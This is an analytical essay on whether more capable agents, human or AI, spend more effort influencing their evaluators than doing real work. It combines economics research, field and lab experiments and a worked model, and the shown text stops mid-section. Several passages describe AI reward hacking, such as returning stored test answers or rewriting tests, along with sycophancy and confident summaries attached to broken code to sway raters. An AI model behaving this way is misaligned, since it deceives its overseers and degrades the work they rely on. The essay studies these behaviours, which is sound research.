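# Whether more capable agents shift effort from productive work toward influencing their evaluators

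## Agents, evaluators and influence activities

In the economics of organisations, an influence activity is an effort to sway a decision-maker rather than to do the underlying job better. For example, a salesperson whose business customer balks at the list price can work harder on the sale or press a product manager for a discount. Simester and Zhang (2014), in *Why Do Salespeople Spend So Much Time Lobbying for Low Prices?*, describe sales forces that spend considerable time pressing for discounts. About 72 per cent of the executives in their survey agreed that salespeople want to charge prices that are too low, according to MIT News' *Why let your sales force influence product prices?*. The salesperson knows whether the customer really has a cheaper offer from a rival or the salesperson just wants an easier sale, but the product manager does not.

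An agent is a person, firm or AI system that does work and is rewarded according to an assessment of it. The evaluator makes that assessment, and can be a supervisor, a regulator, a human rater, an automated test or an AI judge. An agent can seek a higher reward by doing better work or by influencing the evaluator. One argument holds that influence becomes relatively more rewarding as the agent's skill outgrows the evaluator's. An evaluator who cannot follow the finer points of the work cannot reward improvements in them, while the agent's growing skill may well extend to making a good impression. On that reasoning, more capable agents, including AI systems, will put a growing share of their effort into influencing evaluators.

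The argument combines three claims that need separate evidence: that influence happens, that it responds to incentives, and that it grows with skill. For example, an office full of flatterers would show only that influence happens. If the flattery stopped when the boss lost the power to promote, that would show that it responds to incentives. Neither observation would show whether the most capable employees flatter the most.

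### Why discretion invites lobbying

In 1988, the economist Paul Milgrom traced such lobbying to gaps in employment contracts. People usually lose something by changing jobs, and contracts rarely compensate them for what their employer decides after hiring them. So a decision about who moves to the better office can matter a great deal to the people involved and hardly at all to the firm, and a manager with discretion over it should expect to be lobbied. Milgrom proposed limiting managers' discretion most in such cases. *An Economic Approach to Influence Activities in Organizations* (Milgrom and Roberts 1988) added that the people who have the facts needed for a decision often have a personal stake in the outcome, and can slant what they find and what they pass on.

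Milgrom and Roberts (1990), in Alt and Shepsle's *Perspectives on Positive Political Economy*, assume that organisations ignore lobbying wherever they can, and punish it if that fails. Often they can't, because managers cannot commit to doing so. Suppose a firm announces that it will promote its most productive worker. By the end of the year the work is done, and the firm does better by promoting whoever looks best qualified for the new post. Workers expect this, and spend part of the year polishing their credentials at the expense of their jobs. The managers in this example are honest and competent. Milgrom and Roberts distinguish influence costs from the damage that corrupt or meddlesome bosses do, because a better boss would prevent only the latter.

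Discounting what interested parties say does not solve the problem either. Powell (2012), in *An Influence-Cost Model of Firm Boundaries and Organizational Practices*, models two managers, L and R, who disagree about a decision and both see a signal of the facts:

σ = s + λ_L + λ_R + ε

Here s is the true state of affairs, each λ is the slant that one manager puts on the signal, and ε is noise. The manager who decides expects the slant and subtracts it, so in equilibrium nobody is fooled. Managers still slant the signal, because one who presented the facts straight would have the expected slant subtracted anyway and be worse off. In Powell's solution, the size of one manager's slant is the product of four things: the number of decisions the other manager controls, the distance between the two managers' preferred decisions, how much the slanting manager cares, and the weight the decider puts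 on the signal. A more reliable signal attracts more slanting because the decider gives it more weight.

In Powell's model the only loss is the time that managers waste. Milgrom and Roberts think that decisions also suffer when the information is too complicated to disentangle. Their example is the US Congress, which depends on the military to learn what the military needs. Congress cannot tell how much of a spending request reflects rivalry between the services, how much reflects career interests and how much reflects real concern about national security. Even if it could, it would still have to guess what the officers know.

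Defences against influence activities also have drawbacks. Promotion by seniority gives people less reason to court the boss, but it promotes some of the wrong people. Powell says that closed-door policies and flat incentives similarly look like poor management until one considers what would happen without them. In their 1988 paper, Milgrom and Roberts argue that an efficient organisation first restricts access to decision makers and changes its criteria to favour people who do well at productive tasks, and pays people directly to allocate their effort well only as a last resort.

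Tenneco, then the largest American conglomerate, is the case study in the 1990 chapter. It bought Houston Oil and Minerals late in 1980 and planned to run it as an independent subsidiary. Houston had paid its key people large production bonuses. Within a year, 34 per cent of its management, 25 per cent of its explorationists and 19 per cent of its production staff had left, and a Tenneco executive was speaking of the need to "apply the same standard of compensation to everyone". Milgrom and Roberts suggest that employees in other divisions may have coveted the Houston package, or that head office may have seen a chance to cut pay and disbelieved warnings about the consequences. Only the first explanation would count as influence. The reported facts fit both, so the case shows how influence costs could make an acquisition fail but does not establish that they did.

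### Influence that also gets work done

When the evaluator may be a machine, it helps to define influence activity more broadly than Powell's "costly activities aimed at persuading a decision maker", because an agent cannot persuade an automated test but can still try to influence its result. Productive work is effort that raises the real quality of what the agent was asked to do, and influence activity is effort aimed at the evaluator's assessment rather than at that quality.

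Economists have long noticed that some influence is useful. *Subjective Performance Evaluation, Influence Activities, and Bureaucratic Work Behavior* (de Janvry, He and colleagues, 2023), which reports a field experiment among Chinese local civil servants, follows Milgrom and Roberts in distinguishing productive from non-productive influence. A junior official exerts productive influence by putting extra hours into tasks the evaluating supervisor assigned, or by trying to get a place on that supervisor's projects. Non-productive influence includes making the supervisor's tea, fetching the supervisor's children from school, flattering or bribing the supervisor, and providing slanted information.

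In the model that de Janvry and colleagues use, an hour on the evaluator's favourite task adds as much to the organisation's performance as an hour on duties that everyone values, while an hour of tea-making adds nothing. The favourite task and the other duties are rarely worth the same in real organisations. If the favourite task is worth less than the neglected one, productive influence lowers performance by the difference. The agent has still done real work and told no lies, but chose that work because it would be seen.

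Visibility (v) is the share of a real improvement in quality that reaches the evaluator's assessment. If a report gets ten points better and its grade rises by three, v is 0.3. The relative return to influence is what one more hour of influence adds to the assessment, divided by what one more hour of productive work adds. If the ten-point improvement took an hour, and an hour of polishing the cover page would have raised the grade by six points, the relative return is 2. The capability gap is how far the agent's skill at the task exceeds the evaluator's. The argument about capable agents is that the relative return rises as the gap widens.

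### The measure, the judge and the instrument

People often use one word, usually "gaming", for three kinds of conduct that differ in what the agent changes.

Agents can put effort into raising the measure they are judged by instead of achieving the goal behind it. *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studied a medical-device company that required roughly 5,000 employees to send at least 200 queries a month to an internal AI assistant. Query counts bunched at the threshold, and 31 per cent of queries were repeats or unrelated to work. The company later halved the target, branch by branch, which let the researchers estimate the effect. Query volume fell by 30 per cent, with repeated or off-task queries making up about 90 per cent of the fall, while the number of useful queries barely changed. Monthly sales among the sales staff rose by 7 per cent. The 31 per cent is only a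 rough measure of gaming, since some repeats may have been honest second attempts at a question, but the drop strongly suggests that employees had been sending many queries just to meet the target. The technology industry calls this habit "tokenmaxxing", and Amazon shut down an internal AI leaderboard because of it, as Tilo (2026) reported in *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count*.

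Notice that the employees in the medical-device company persuaded nobody. The company's count was accurate: they really did send the queries.

An agent who persuades changes how the evaluator interprets the work and the figures, without changing either. Examples are a salesperson arguing for a discount and a division head explaining to headquarters that a bad year was really an investment. Persuasion works only if the evaluator's beliefs can change and the evaluator has some discretion to act on them.

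Another kind of influence is altering the means of measurement. Powell imagines two managers who disagree about whether a marketing campaign should stress durability or novelty, one of whom changes the wording of the questions that consumer focus groups answer. The answers would be tallied correctly, and the decision maker might interpret them sensibly, but the questions themselves would be biased. A pupil who breaks into the school office to change the answer key also alters the means of measurement.

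The distinction matters mostly because the remedies differ. Lowering a target, as the medical-device company did, reduces the pressure to manipulate the measure but doesn't stop a subordinate from charming the boss. Restricting access to the boss stops that but leaves the query count as easy to inflate as before. Neither remedy keeps an agent from biasing a focus-group questionnaire. The categories overlap in practice, since an agent may bias an instrument in order to persuade, but evidence about one is poor evidence about the others.

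### Hard cases

A researcher who spends a week making the paper on a good result easy to follow is doing part of the job, though a strict reading of the definition might call that work influence because it affects readers' assessments. Clear writing also raises v, since it lets readers see more of the result's real quality. A helpful test is whether the same effort would have done as much for a bad result. Clear exposition of a flawed proof makes the flaw easier to find, whereas a grand opening paragraph makes a sound proof and a flawed one seem better by the same amount.

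Lobbying by salespeople can give a firm useful information about demand. In Simester and Zhang's model, which is supported by interviews and a survey, the firm requires salespeople to produce evidence, for instance that the client is considering a rival's product. This evidence is fairly easy to get when demand is weak. When demand is strong it is harder to get, and the salesperson does better to close the deal than to spend time on the paperwork. The firm can therefore profit from allowing lobbying, even though the process looks like pure bureaucracy. "The explanation is all about the sales force knowing more than the firm," Simester told MIT News. An agent who knows more than its evaluator can thus be worth listening to, provided the process makes false claims harder to support than true ones. Simester and Zhang acknowledge that the result may not hold where the sales force's information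 is worse than the firm's.

An employee who documents everything is harder to classify. The log may be meant to save a successor months of confusion, to make the employee look diligent to a supervisor, or both. De Janvry and colleagues say influence is hard to study partly because an observer who sees the behaviour cannot readily infer the intention, since the employee may simply be hardworking. Documentation can also be defensive. In Milgrom and Roberts's account, a division with high salaries has to prepare its justification in advance because other divisions may want the money. It is easier to ask whether anybody uses the log, and what the employee would otherwise have produced in that time, than to look for a motive, which is probably the wrong test.

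Whether an agent's effort is productive work or influence depends on whose goal counts, as a lawyer's work shows. A client hires a lawyer to sway the judge, so doing that well is productive work for the client. Influence would be whatever the lawyer does to look good to the client without improving the case, such as writing a long and pointless memorandum. Milgrom and Roberts, however, treat much litigation as an influence cost to society, because courts that welcome novel arguments act like managers with discretion, and talented people then spend their careers competing for sums that the courts might award. The same hour of legal work can therefore be productive for the client and an influence cost to society.

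Finally, suppose an AI model writes correct code with a confident summary, and the person rating it reads the summary more closely than the code. Telling whether the summary is productive work or influence requires looking at many of the model's outputs, good and bad. If its summaries are confident when its code works and hesitant when it doesn't, the confidence is informative and the rater is right to rely on it. If the model attaches the same confident summary to broken code, the summary is influence, even when the code happens to be correct.

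### Reward, reward hacking and sycophancy

The explanation of how a model would come to write such summaries starts with training. In machine learning, a reward is a number that a training procedure assigns to a model's output. The procedure then adjusts the model to make outputs like those that scored well more likely. This can happen without the model wanting the reward or knowing that it exists.

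In human-feedback training, a model's reward comes from human raters, who score or compare its outputs, or from a second model trained to imitate their ratings. Developers commonly train this second evaluator because a training run needs far more scores than people have time to give. If raters tend to prefer confident summaries, training will push the model towards confident summaries, regardless of the quality of the code they describe.

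Reward hacking, or specification gaming, means scoring well on a measure without achieving what it is meant to measure. Suppose a coding model's reward is the number of tests its program passes. The program could leave the tests unchanged but recognise their inputs and return stored answers, or it could rewrite the tests. Researchers call both reward hacking, although they need different safeguards.

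Sycophancy, the tendency of an AI model to tell people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy, belongs with persuasion. The economist Canice Prendergast published a theory of the human version, "yes men", in 1993, which *Dysmemic Pressure* (2025), a paper on how information degrades in organisations, summarises. A subordinate finds something that contradicts what the boss believes. If the subordinate reports it, the boss may doubt the subordinate's competence or start an audit that damages goodwill. Where audits are expensive, the boss falls back on prior beliefs, and a subordinate who expects this shades the report to match them. In the theory, being judged by someone with opinions is enough to cause this, even in subordinates who are not servile by temperament.

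## The condition under which greater skill favours influence

In Prendergast's theory, subordinates slant their reports toward the boss's view because they gain more from agreeing than from being candid. A more skilful subordinate might do this more, less or just as much, depending on how skill changes the gain from agreeing relative to the gain from doing the work well. Economists have a standard method for analysing such choices, developed for jobs with several tasks.

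### One budget of attention

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, discuss a dispute about paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to neglect creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills that appear on standardised tests. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that when a job has several tasks, incentive pay both motivates hard work and directs attention among the tasks. They also cite a ninth-grade teacher in South Carolina who passed test answers to her students to improve her own performance rating.

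In the simplest version of their model, the agent chooses an amount of effort t for each task, at a personal cost C. The employer cannot see effort but has a noisy measure of performance on each task, and pays a rate α for each unit of it. The agent keeps adding effort to a task until the last bit costs as much as it earns:

α_i = C_i(t)

Here α_i is the rate of pay on task i, and C_i is the agent's marginal cost of effort on that task. Suppose that all the tasks draw on the same attention, so that the cost depends only on the total. The marginal cost is then the same for every task, and the agent spends each hour where the marginal reward is highest. An agent who divides the day between two tasks must earn the same from the last hour of each. If the employer cannot measure one task and therefore pays nothing for it, any reward for the other leads the agent to spend no time on the unmeasured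 task.

Holmstrom and Milgrom use this to explain why home-remodelling contracts rarely include a bonus for finishing on time. A homeowner can measure delay, but not courtesy or attention to detail. If those qualities are essential, the best contract of the kind they study pays a fixed fee, even when the contractor does not mind risk. In their model, the contractor still works for a fixed fee because people are assumed to enjoy work up to a point. A contractor who gains nothing by favouring one task over another is also willing to divide the time as the homeowner prefers.

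All this holds only if tasks compete for the agent's attention. If teaching basic skills made it easier for a teacher to teach higher-order thinking, a reward for the measured task would also encourage the unmeasured one.

Influencing an evaluator is another use of an agent's attention. Holmstrom and Milgrom list influence activities among the "personal business" that bureaucracies try to limit, and they regard rigid rules as a sensible response where performance is hard to measure and reward. But they take the agent's abilities as given and ask what contract an employer should offer. A simpler model can show what happens when those abilities change.

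### Ten hours and two activities

Suppose an analyst has ten hours to prepare a report, which a manager will grade. The analyst spends e hours on research and writing, and i hours on winning the manager over, for instance by praising the manager's earlier decisions. The grade is

Score = v·a·√e + b·√i, with e + i = 10

The real quality of the report is a·√e, where a is the analyst's productivity. As before, v is visibility and b is the analyst's skill at influence. The square roots give both activities diminishing returns, so the first hour on either does more than the ninth. The model is an illustration, and its numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

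One more hour of work adds about v·a/(2√e) to the grade, and one more hour of influence adds about b/(2√i). As long as one of these is larger, the analyst gains by moving time towards it. The analyst therefore stops adjusting when the two are equal, which gives

i/e = (b/(v·a))²

The fraction b/(v·a) is the relative return to influence when the analyst splits the ten hours evenly. The comparison needs a fixed split because an analyst who has chosen the best split always earns the same from the last hour of each activity.

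| Case | Productivity (a) | Visibility (v) | Influence skill (b) | Hours of influence | Real quality | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Beginner | 1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| B. Expert whose manager follows the work | 2 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| C. Expert whose manager follows about half of it | 2 | 0.45 | 0.9 | 5 | 4.47 | 4.02 |
| D. Expert whose manager follows little of it | 2 | 0.225 | 0.9 | 8 | 2.83 | 3.18 |

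In case A, the beginner works on the report for nine hours and spends one hour influencing the manager. The expert in case B is twice as good at both activities and divides the day in the same way, so the report is twice as good. In case C, the manager sees only 45 per cent of any improvement, and the expert is three times as good at influence as the beginner. The expert now spends half the day on influence, but the report is still much better than the beginner's. In case D, the manager sees half as much of any improvement as in case C. The expert works on the report for only two hours and produces a worse one than the beginner, but gets a slightly higher grade.

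### Skill has to grow unevenly

Greater skill does not by itself shift effort toward influence, as case B shows. The share of time spent on influence rises only if influence skill grows by a larger factor than productivity multiplied by visibility. Between cases A and C, productivity doubles and visibility halves, so their product stays at 0.9 and the whole change in behaviour comes from the tripling of influence skill. Had that skill stayed at the beginner's 0.3, the expert in case C would have spent one hour on influence, like the beginner, even though the manager missed more than half of the improvement. Falling visibility therefore does not raise the share by itself if productivity rises as fast, but it does if influence skill keeps pace with productivity, because the hours of influence per hour of work then depend only on visibility and quadruple each time it halves.

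If productivity doubles while visibility and influence skill stay the same, the time the beginner spends on influence falls from an hour to 16 minutes. Qiu, Yu and Xu (2026) use a version of this assumption in *Performance Manipulation*, where each contestant's score is the sum of the results of two kinds of effort. Creative effort adds more to the score the more expertise a contestant has. Mechanistic effort, such as trying out settings by brute force, adds the same amount for everyone. They prove that competition for prizes pushes less skilled contestants into extra mechanistic effort, but not highly skilled ones.

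Qiu and colleagues then looked at nearly 1,500 scripts from Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, all written before the surge in generative AI that followed ChatGPT. They had a language model count the creative and mechanistic techniques in each script. Highly skilled contestants used about 50 per cent more creative techniques than less skilled ones, and about the same number of mechanistic ones. This fits their model, but mechanistic effort is only a loose stand-in for influence, since brute-force tuning often does improve a program. The number of techniques is also only a rough guide to the time spent on them. Still, greater skill shifted the mix towards the work that the organisers wanted. *The Paradox of Power*, by Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith, describes a parallel in conflict, where the poorer side invests relatively more in fighting.

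In the same model, better AI tools raise the return to mechanistic effort for all contestants. Once the tools are good enough, even the most expert contestants abandon creative effort, and scores no longer show who is skilled. Better tools can therefore have the same effect as growth in the analyst's own influence skill in cases C and D.

Influence and real quality can also rise together. The expert in case C spends five times as long on influence as the beginner but produces a report that is 49 per cent better. Because the expert is twice as productive, the report would be worse than the beginner's only if the expert spent more than 7.75 of the ten hours on influence. An organisation's most able people could therefore do the most lobbying and also the best work. Improving results are not evidence against the argument about capable agents, because it concerns how they divide their effort.

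A better measure of the damage is the shortfall from the report the same analyst could have written in ten hours of undistracted work. This shortfall is 5 per cent for the beginner, 29 per cent for the expert in case C, and 55 per cent for the expert in case D. A manager cannot see it from the finished report alone or by comparing the expert with the beginner.

### What depends on the square root

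The direction of these changes does not depend on the square root. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply Holmstrom and Milgrom's framework to AI systems and prove a more general result. When an agent divides a fixed budget among several activities, each with its own pattern of diminishing returns, a change in rewards never increases effort on the activity whose reward rose by the smallest factor or fell by the largest. With two activities, raising b/(v·a) therefore increases the time spent on influence or leaves it unchanged.

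The amounts do depend on it. If some other power p between 0 and 1 replaces the square root in both terms, the split becomes

i/e = (b/(v·a))^(1/(1−p))

With p = 0.8, returns diminish slowly and the analyst responds sharply. The beginner spends two and a half minutes on influence. The expert in case D spends 9.7 hours on it and produces a report about an eighth as good as the beginner's. With p = 0.2, returns diminish quickly. The beginner spends two hours on influence and the expert seven, and the expert's report is 64 per cent better than the beginner's. So the most alarming result in the table, an expert who does worse work than a beginner, depends on the assumed curve. As p approaches 1, the analyst puts nearly all the time into whichever activity has the higher return, as in Holmstrom and Milgrom's case of a single pool of attention.

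The square root also makes the first minute of influencing extremely productive, so everyone does at least a little. Real influence often has a barrier to entry, such as the risk of getting caught. An agent facing such a barrier would do no influencing until the relative return was high enough. Wang and Huang conjecture that AI systems have a capability threshold of this kind, but they give only a partial proof.

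Greater speed can also shift effort toward influence. An analyst who does everything twice as fast has the equivalent of twenty hours instead of ten. If research and influence have the same curve of diminishing returns, the analyst divides the extra time in the old proportions. But if further research soon adds little to the report, while winning over more colleagues still helps, most of the extra time goes into influence. This happens even though visibility has not changed and the analyst is no more persuasive per effective hour.

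The result depends more on the formula adding influence to the visible quality of the work than on its square root. If influence multiplied visible quality, the analyst would spend five hours on each activity whatever the values of a, b and v. Some polish works this way, since a good presentation can help a strong report more than a weak one. The additive form suits influence that helps bad work as much as good, such as a grand opening paragraph on a flawed proof. Where influence and substance reinforce each other, growing skill may not change how effort is divided between them.

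### The evaluator chooses the scoring rule

So far the manager has only handed out grades. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, consider what an evaluator can achieve by choosing the scoring rule. In their model, the agent divides a fixed amount of effort among several actions. The evaluator sees only the features these actions affect, such as marks, and combines those features into a score.

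Their main example is a student who can study, cheat on the test or copy homework answers from the internet. Suppose marks rise in proportion to effort, and an hour of studying adds two units to both the test mark and the homework mark, while an hour of cheating adds three to the test mark only and an hour of copying adds three to the homework mark only. If only the test counts, the student should cheat. But matching an hour of studying on both marks takes 40 minutes of cheating and 40 minutes of copying, or 80 minutes in all. Studying is the best use of the time if the teacher bases between one third and two thirds of the grade on the test, even though it is the slower way to raise either mark.

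The general condition for this example is

(studying's effect on the test ÷ cheating's effect) + (studying's effect on homework ÷ copying's effect) ≥ 1

With the numbers above, the sum is 2/3 + 2/3, which is over 1. If cheating and copying each added five units an hour, the sum would be 0.8, and no scoring rule that rewards higher marks would induce the student to study, because the student would always do better by swapping study for a mixture of cheating and copying. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that if any rule of this type can induce a particular division of effort, a weighted sum can too. The size of the effort budget and how quickly returns diminish affect the right weights, but not whether such a rule exists.

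Skill affects this result only through the rates at which one action can replace another. A student who becomes twice as quick at studying, cheating and copying is no harder to steer than before, like the expert in case B. If cheating and copying improve faster than studying, the student eventually passes a threshold beyond which no change of weights will encourage studying. Until then, the teacher's choice of rule determines whether the student learns or games the grading. Similarly, a restaurant owner on a review site can buy fake reviews or pay people to check in, but each trick improves only one number, while better food improves both. A site that ranks restaurants on a balance of reviews and check-ins gives owners more reason to cook well.

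To use this result, a teacher has to know how each action affects each mark. Kleinberg and Raghavan assume this knowledge, and also assume a single type of agent that optimises perfectly. They left pass-or-fail rules as an open question, which *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) takes up, along with agents who do not fully understand the rule. Podimata, in *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality*, describes a finding that designing rules to encourage improvement and discourage gaming is equivalent to working out which features cause good outcomes. This makes the evaluator's task look harder, and an evaluator less capable than the agent is probably badly placed to do it.

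### Four premises

Whether real agents behave like the analyst in cases C and D depends on four premises:

1. Agents move effort when the returns change. If habit or workplace rules fix how they spend their hours, the relative return to influence can rise without any effect.
2. Visibility falls as the capability gap widens. If the manager can still recognise good work after the analyst has become an expert, v stays at 0.9, and only a faster growth of influence skill than of productivity can tilt the balance.
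3. Influence skill keeps up with productive skill. If it stands still while productivity doubles, visibility has to fall by more than half before the analyst spends any more time on influence.
4. The agent cares about the assessment and not about the work itself.

The fourth premise matters more than it might seem to. In the AI setting, Wang and Huang use a number λ between 0 and 1 for the weight that an agent's behaviour gives to its evaluation rather than to what its designer really wants. They would estimate λ by comparing how the agent behaves with and without evaluation, so it describes conduct and implies nothing about motives. The same idea applies to the analyst, who might maximise λ times the grade plus (1 − λ) times the real quality of the report.

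In case D, an analyst who cares only about the grade spends eight hours on influence. One who gives the grade and the quality of the report equal weight spends 1.2 hours, and the quality rises from 2.83 to 5.94. Even a 10 per cent weight on quality cuts influence to 6.4 hours and makes the report better than the beginner's. A small concern for quality has such a large effect because it covers all of the report's quality, while the grade reflects only the little that the manager sees.

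Whether a weaker reward shifts effort towards work also depends on whether the agent cares about the work. An analyst who has ten hours to fill and cares only about the grade divides them the same way whether the bonus is large or small, because a smaller bonus cuts the returns to work and to influence by the same proportion. An analyst who also cares about the report spends more of those hours on work when the bonus is smaller. Holmstrom and Milgrom's fixed fee similarly relies on a contractor who will do a reasonable amount of work without any bonus.

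*Are you a good employee or simply a good guy?* (Corgnet and Rodriguez-Lara, 2013) models an employer who sees an employee's output and a supervision signal about effort, which the employee can manipulate. This possibility leads the employer to offer weaker incentives. If manipulation takes enough time away from production, however, the employer may do better with a contract that deters it altogether, and that contract can carry strong incentives. In some cases the employer does best not to supervise at all, even if supervision costs almost nothing.

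## Whether people move effort between work and influence when the returns change

Testing the first premise, that agents move effort when the returns change, requires a comparison in which only the returns differ. De Janvry and colleagues made one by lowering the return to influence for randomly chosen employees and comparing their work with that of the others.

### Two supervisors, one evaluation

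The experiment took place inside "3+1 Supports", a Chinese government programme that hires more than 30,000 college graduates a year on two-year contracts as clerks, teachers and nurses in rural townships. Most of them hope for a permanent post afterwards, and about 40 per cent in the two provinces studied get one. Each graduate has two bosses, a party leader and an administrative leader. Both assign tasks, but only one writes the evaluation on which the permanent post depends.

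In September 2017 the researchers enrolled all 3,785 graduates then working for the two provinces, in 788 townships. A random draw decided which of a graduate's two supervisors would be the evaluator. Two thirds of the graduates learned who it was at the start of the year (the revealed scheme). The other third knew only that each supervisor had an even chance of being the evaluator (the masked scheme). The researchers did not tell the supervisors under either scheme. The following June they collected ratings from both supervisors and from up to five colleagues in the same office, whose opinions did not affect the decision on the permanent post.

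De Janvry and colleagues set out a small model of what should happen. A graduate divides a fixed number of hours among shared work that both supervisors value (X), tasks that only supervisor j assigns or notices (x_j), and flattery of supervisor j (u_j). Supervisor j's rating is

Y_j = αX + x_j + u_j

where α is the weight that supervisors give to shared work. The organisation's performance is X + x_1 + x_2, which leaves flattery out. An hour of shared work adds α to the rating that counts, whoever gives it. An hour spent on one supervisor's own tasks, or on making that supervisor's tea, adds 1 if the graduate knows that this supervisor is the evaluator, and only a half on average if the odds are even. Masking therefore halves the relative return to influence, from 1/α to 1/(2α). Each activity also becomes more tiresome the more of it a graduate does, so graduates should move some of their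 hours into shared work but not all of them.

The predictions are that a known evaluator will give higher ratings than the other supervisor, and that masking will remove this difference and raise the other supervisor's rating. Masking could raise or lower the evaluator's own rating, because the evaluator gets more shared work but less personal attention.

### How the ratings and the pay changed

De Janvry and colleagues found that known evaluators gave higher ratings than non-evaluators, and that this difference disappeared when the evaluator's identity was masked. Their estimate of 0.24 standard deviations measures how far the difference between the two supervisors' scores moves when the evaluator's role passes from one to the other. The average gap between an evaluator and a non-evaluator is therefore about half as large, or roughly 0.16 points on a seven-point scale. A small gap is what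 one would expect when both supervisors are watching the same person work.

| Measure | Average | Change under masking |
|---|---|---|
| Colleagues' rating (1–7) | 5.23 | +0.217 |
| Colleagues who would recommend a permanent post | 87% | +3.5 points |
| Evaluator's rating (1–7) | 5.19 | +0.05 (not significant) |
| Other supervisor's rating (1–7) | 5.11 | +0.215 |
| Monthly pay, all graduates (yuan) | 2,104 | +49 |
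| Monthly pay, nurses (yuan) | 1,852 | +116 |

The rise in colleagues' ratings is about as large as the difference between graduates of four-year and three-year colleges. On average, 71 per cent of colleagues placed the graduate in the top tenth of the organisation. Such politeness makes the level of the ratings nearly meaningless, but it should have affected both schemes alike.

Pay is a more objective measure. The basic wage is fixed, so the extra 49 yuan a month, about 2.3 per cent, came from bonuses such as those for attendance and overtime. As far as the researchers know, these bonuses do not depend on the yearly evaluation. Nurses earn about 20 yuan for each night shift, so their extra 116 yuan equals the pay for nearly six more night shifts a month. But the sample had only 193 nurses, and the estimate is borderline significant.

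The graduates had good reason to care about the evaluator's rating, since each extra point was associated with a 7-percentage-point higher chance of a permanent post. The other supervisor's rating did not predict who got a post once the evaluator's was taken into account. Colleagues judged the masked graduates' work to be better, but these graduates were no more likely to win permanent posts.

Between the two surveys the study lost 929 graduates, or 24.5 per cent. In most cases the graduate or a supervisor had moved to another post, which broke the pairing. Others (7.4 per cent of the sample) had passed the regular civil service exam or gone to graduate school. Losses this large could create a false result if, for example, weaker graduates tended to leave the masked group. De Janvry and colleagues found that masking did not predict who left, and that leavers differed from stayers in similar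 ways under both schemes. They also calculated Lee bounds, which trim the best or worst performers from whichever group kept more of its members, to see how far selective leaving could have changed the results. Most of the results held up, with more uncertainty about pay. The comparison of supervisors' ratings uses less data because it requires answers from both supervisors, which the researchers had for 1,940 graduates, about half of those who started.

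About 65 per cent of the supervisors in the revealed scheme said they did not know their role until they had finished rating. The evaluator's edge was almost the same whether they knew or not, which suggests it did not come from evaluators asking for favours or taking more interest in the graduate. The gain from masking was also about as large in comparison with graduates who had drawn the supervisor they preferred, so it did not come from graduates giving up when they learned that an unsympathetic boss would judge them.

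### Favourite tasks and flattery

The graduates did something for their evaluators, but it is less clear what. Under the revealed scheme, they reported that slightly more of their tasks came from the evaluator, were about 7 percentage points more likely to name one of that supervisor's tasks as their most important, and said they had improved more in the areas that supervisor valued. None of these patterns appeared under masking. Supervisors reported no difference in the number of tasks they assigned, which suggests that the graduates' attention changed rather than the supervisors' demands. The three results rely on graduates' self-reports and are only weakly significant when taken together. They are consistent with graduates working harder on whatever the evaluator could see.

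The evidence of flattery is weaker. About 15 per cent of graduates said that the relationship with their supervisors was the hardest part of the job. Masking lowered that figure by 3 percentage points but did not change worries about colleagues. Masked graduates were also slightly more likely to think that hard work pays off. Less flattery could explain these answers, but so could less anxiety about a single boss. De Janvry and colleagues say that they could not observe flattery directly, and they take no strong position on how common it was.

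Hometown ties provide a better clue. Evaluators rated graduates from their own county about 0.19 points higher under the revealed scheme and no higher under the masked one. Evaluators' fondness for people from home should be the same under both schemes, so the difference probably came from what graduates did once they knew that someone from their county would judge them. They could have done personal favors, such as making tea, or extra work on that supervisor's projects.

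The distinction affects how much the organisation gained. In the model, total performance rises only by the hours that graduates stop spending on flattery, which the experiment could barely measure. Moving an hour from the evaluator's pet project to shared work would please colleagues, who see the shared work, but leave the total unchanged. The higher bonuses suggest that the total rose modestly. Masking which supervisor's evaluation counts may not improve performance if one supervisor is a much better judge of the work.

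### A button that raises the score

Researchers can observe influence in a laboratory by fixing how much time it takes. Corgnet, Martin and colleagues (2019), in *On the Merit of Equal Pay*, asked 224 students at an American university to add up tables of 36 small numbers without pen or paper, in two periods of ten minutes. The students worked in groups of four. Each correct table added 40 cents to the group's pot and each wrong one removed 20, and students could browse the internet instead of working. In half of the groups, students could also use a "boost" once a minute. It added 40 cents to a student's recorded output but nothing to the pot, and it froze the student's screen for 30 seconds.

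An average student took about a minute to add up a table. Half a minute of boosting therefore raised recorded output as much as a minute of adding up, which makes the relative return to influence about 2. In half of the groups, each member received a quarter of the pot, so boosting earned nothing. In the other half, each member's share was proportional to their recorded output, so boosting increased that share.

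Under proportional pay, 93 per cent of students boosted in a given period, 5.5 times on average. Under equal shares, 33 per cent boosted, 0.8 times on average, and about half of those did it only once, perhaps out of curiosity. The gap widened with practice, as boosting became more common in the second period under proportional pay and less common under equal shares.

Groups on proportional pay produced 26.3 per cent less when they could boost than when they could not. Being able to boost made no significant difference to groups on equal shares. As a result, groups on equal shares produced 28.7 per cent more than those on proportional pay when boosting was possible. When it was impossible, groups on proportional pay produced slightly more, but the difference was not significant.

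Corgnet and colleagues attribute about half of the loss to time spent behind frozen screens, which they put at 13.8 per cent of the time available. They attribute the other half to weaker incentives, since another dollar of real output earned a student only 58 cents when group members could boost, and a full dollar when they could not. But a freeze takes up 5 per cent of a ten-minute period, so the 5.5 freezes they count take up 27.5 per cent. The lower figure comes from dividing one period's freezes by the length of both periods. If the counts are right, lost time is enough to explain the whole fall in output, leaving little for weaker incentives to explain. That would support the first premise more clearly than the published result does, because effort would simply have moved from work to influence.

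### When a manager sets the pay

In the second experiment, with 248 participants, each manager oversaw three employees for five periods. The manager always received 40 per cent of the group's output. In some groups the employees split the rest equally, and in others the manager divided it as they chose at the end of each period. The manager could watch each employee's recorded output on a screen and learned the group's true total when the period ended. Employees could now choose the size of a boost, but implausibly high output might arouse suspicion.

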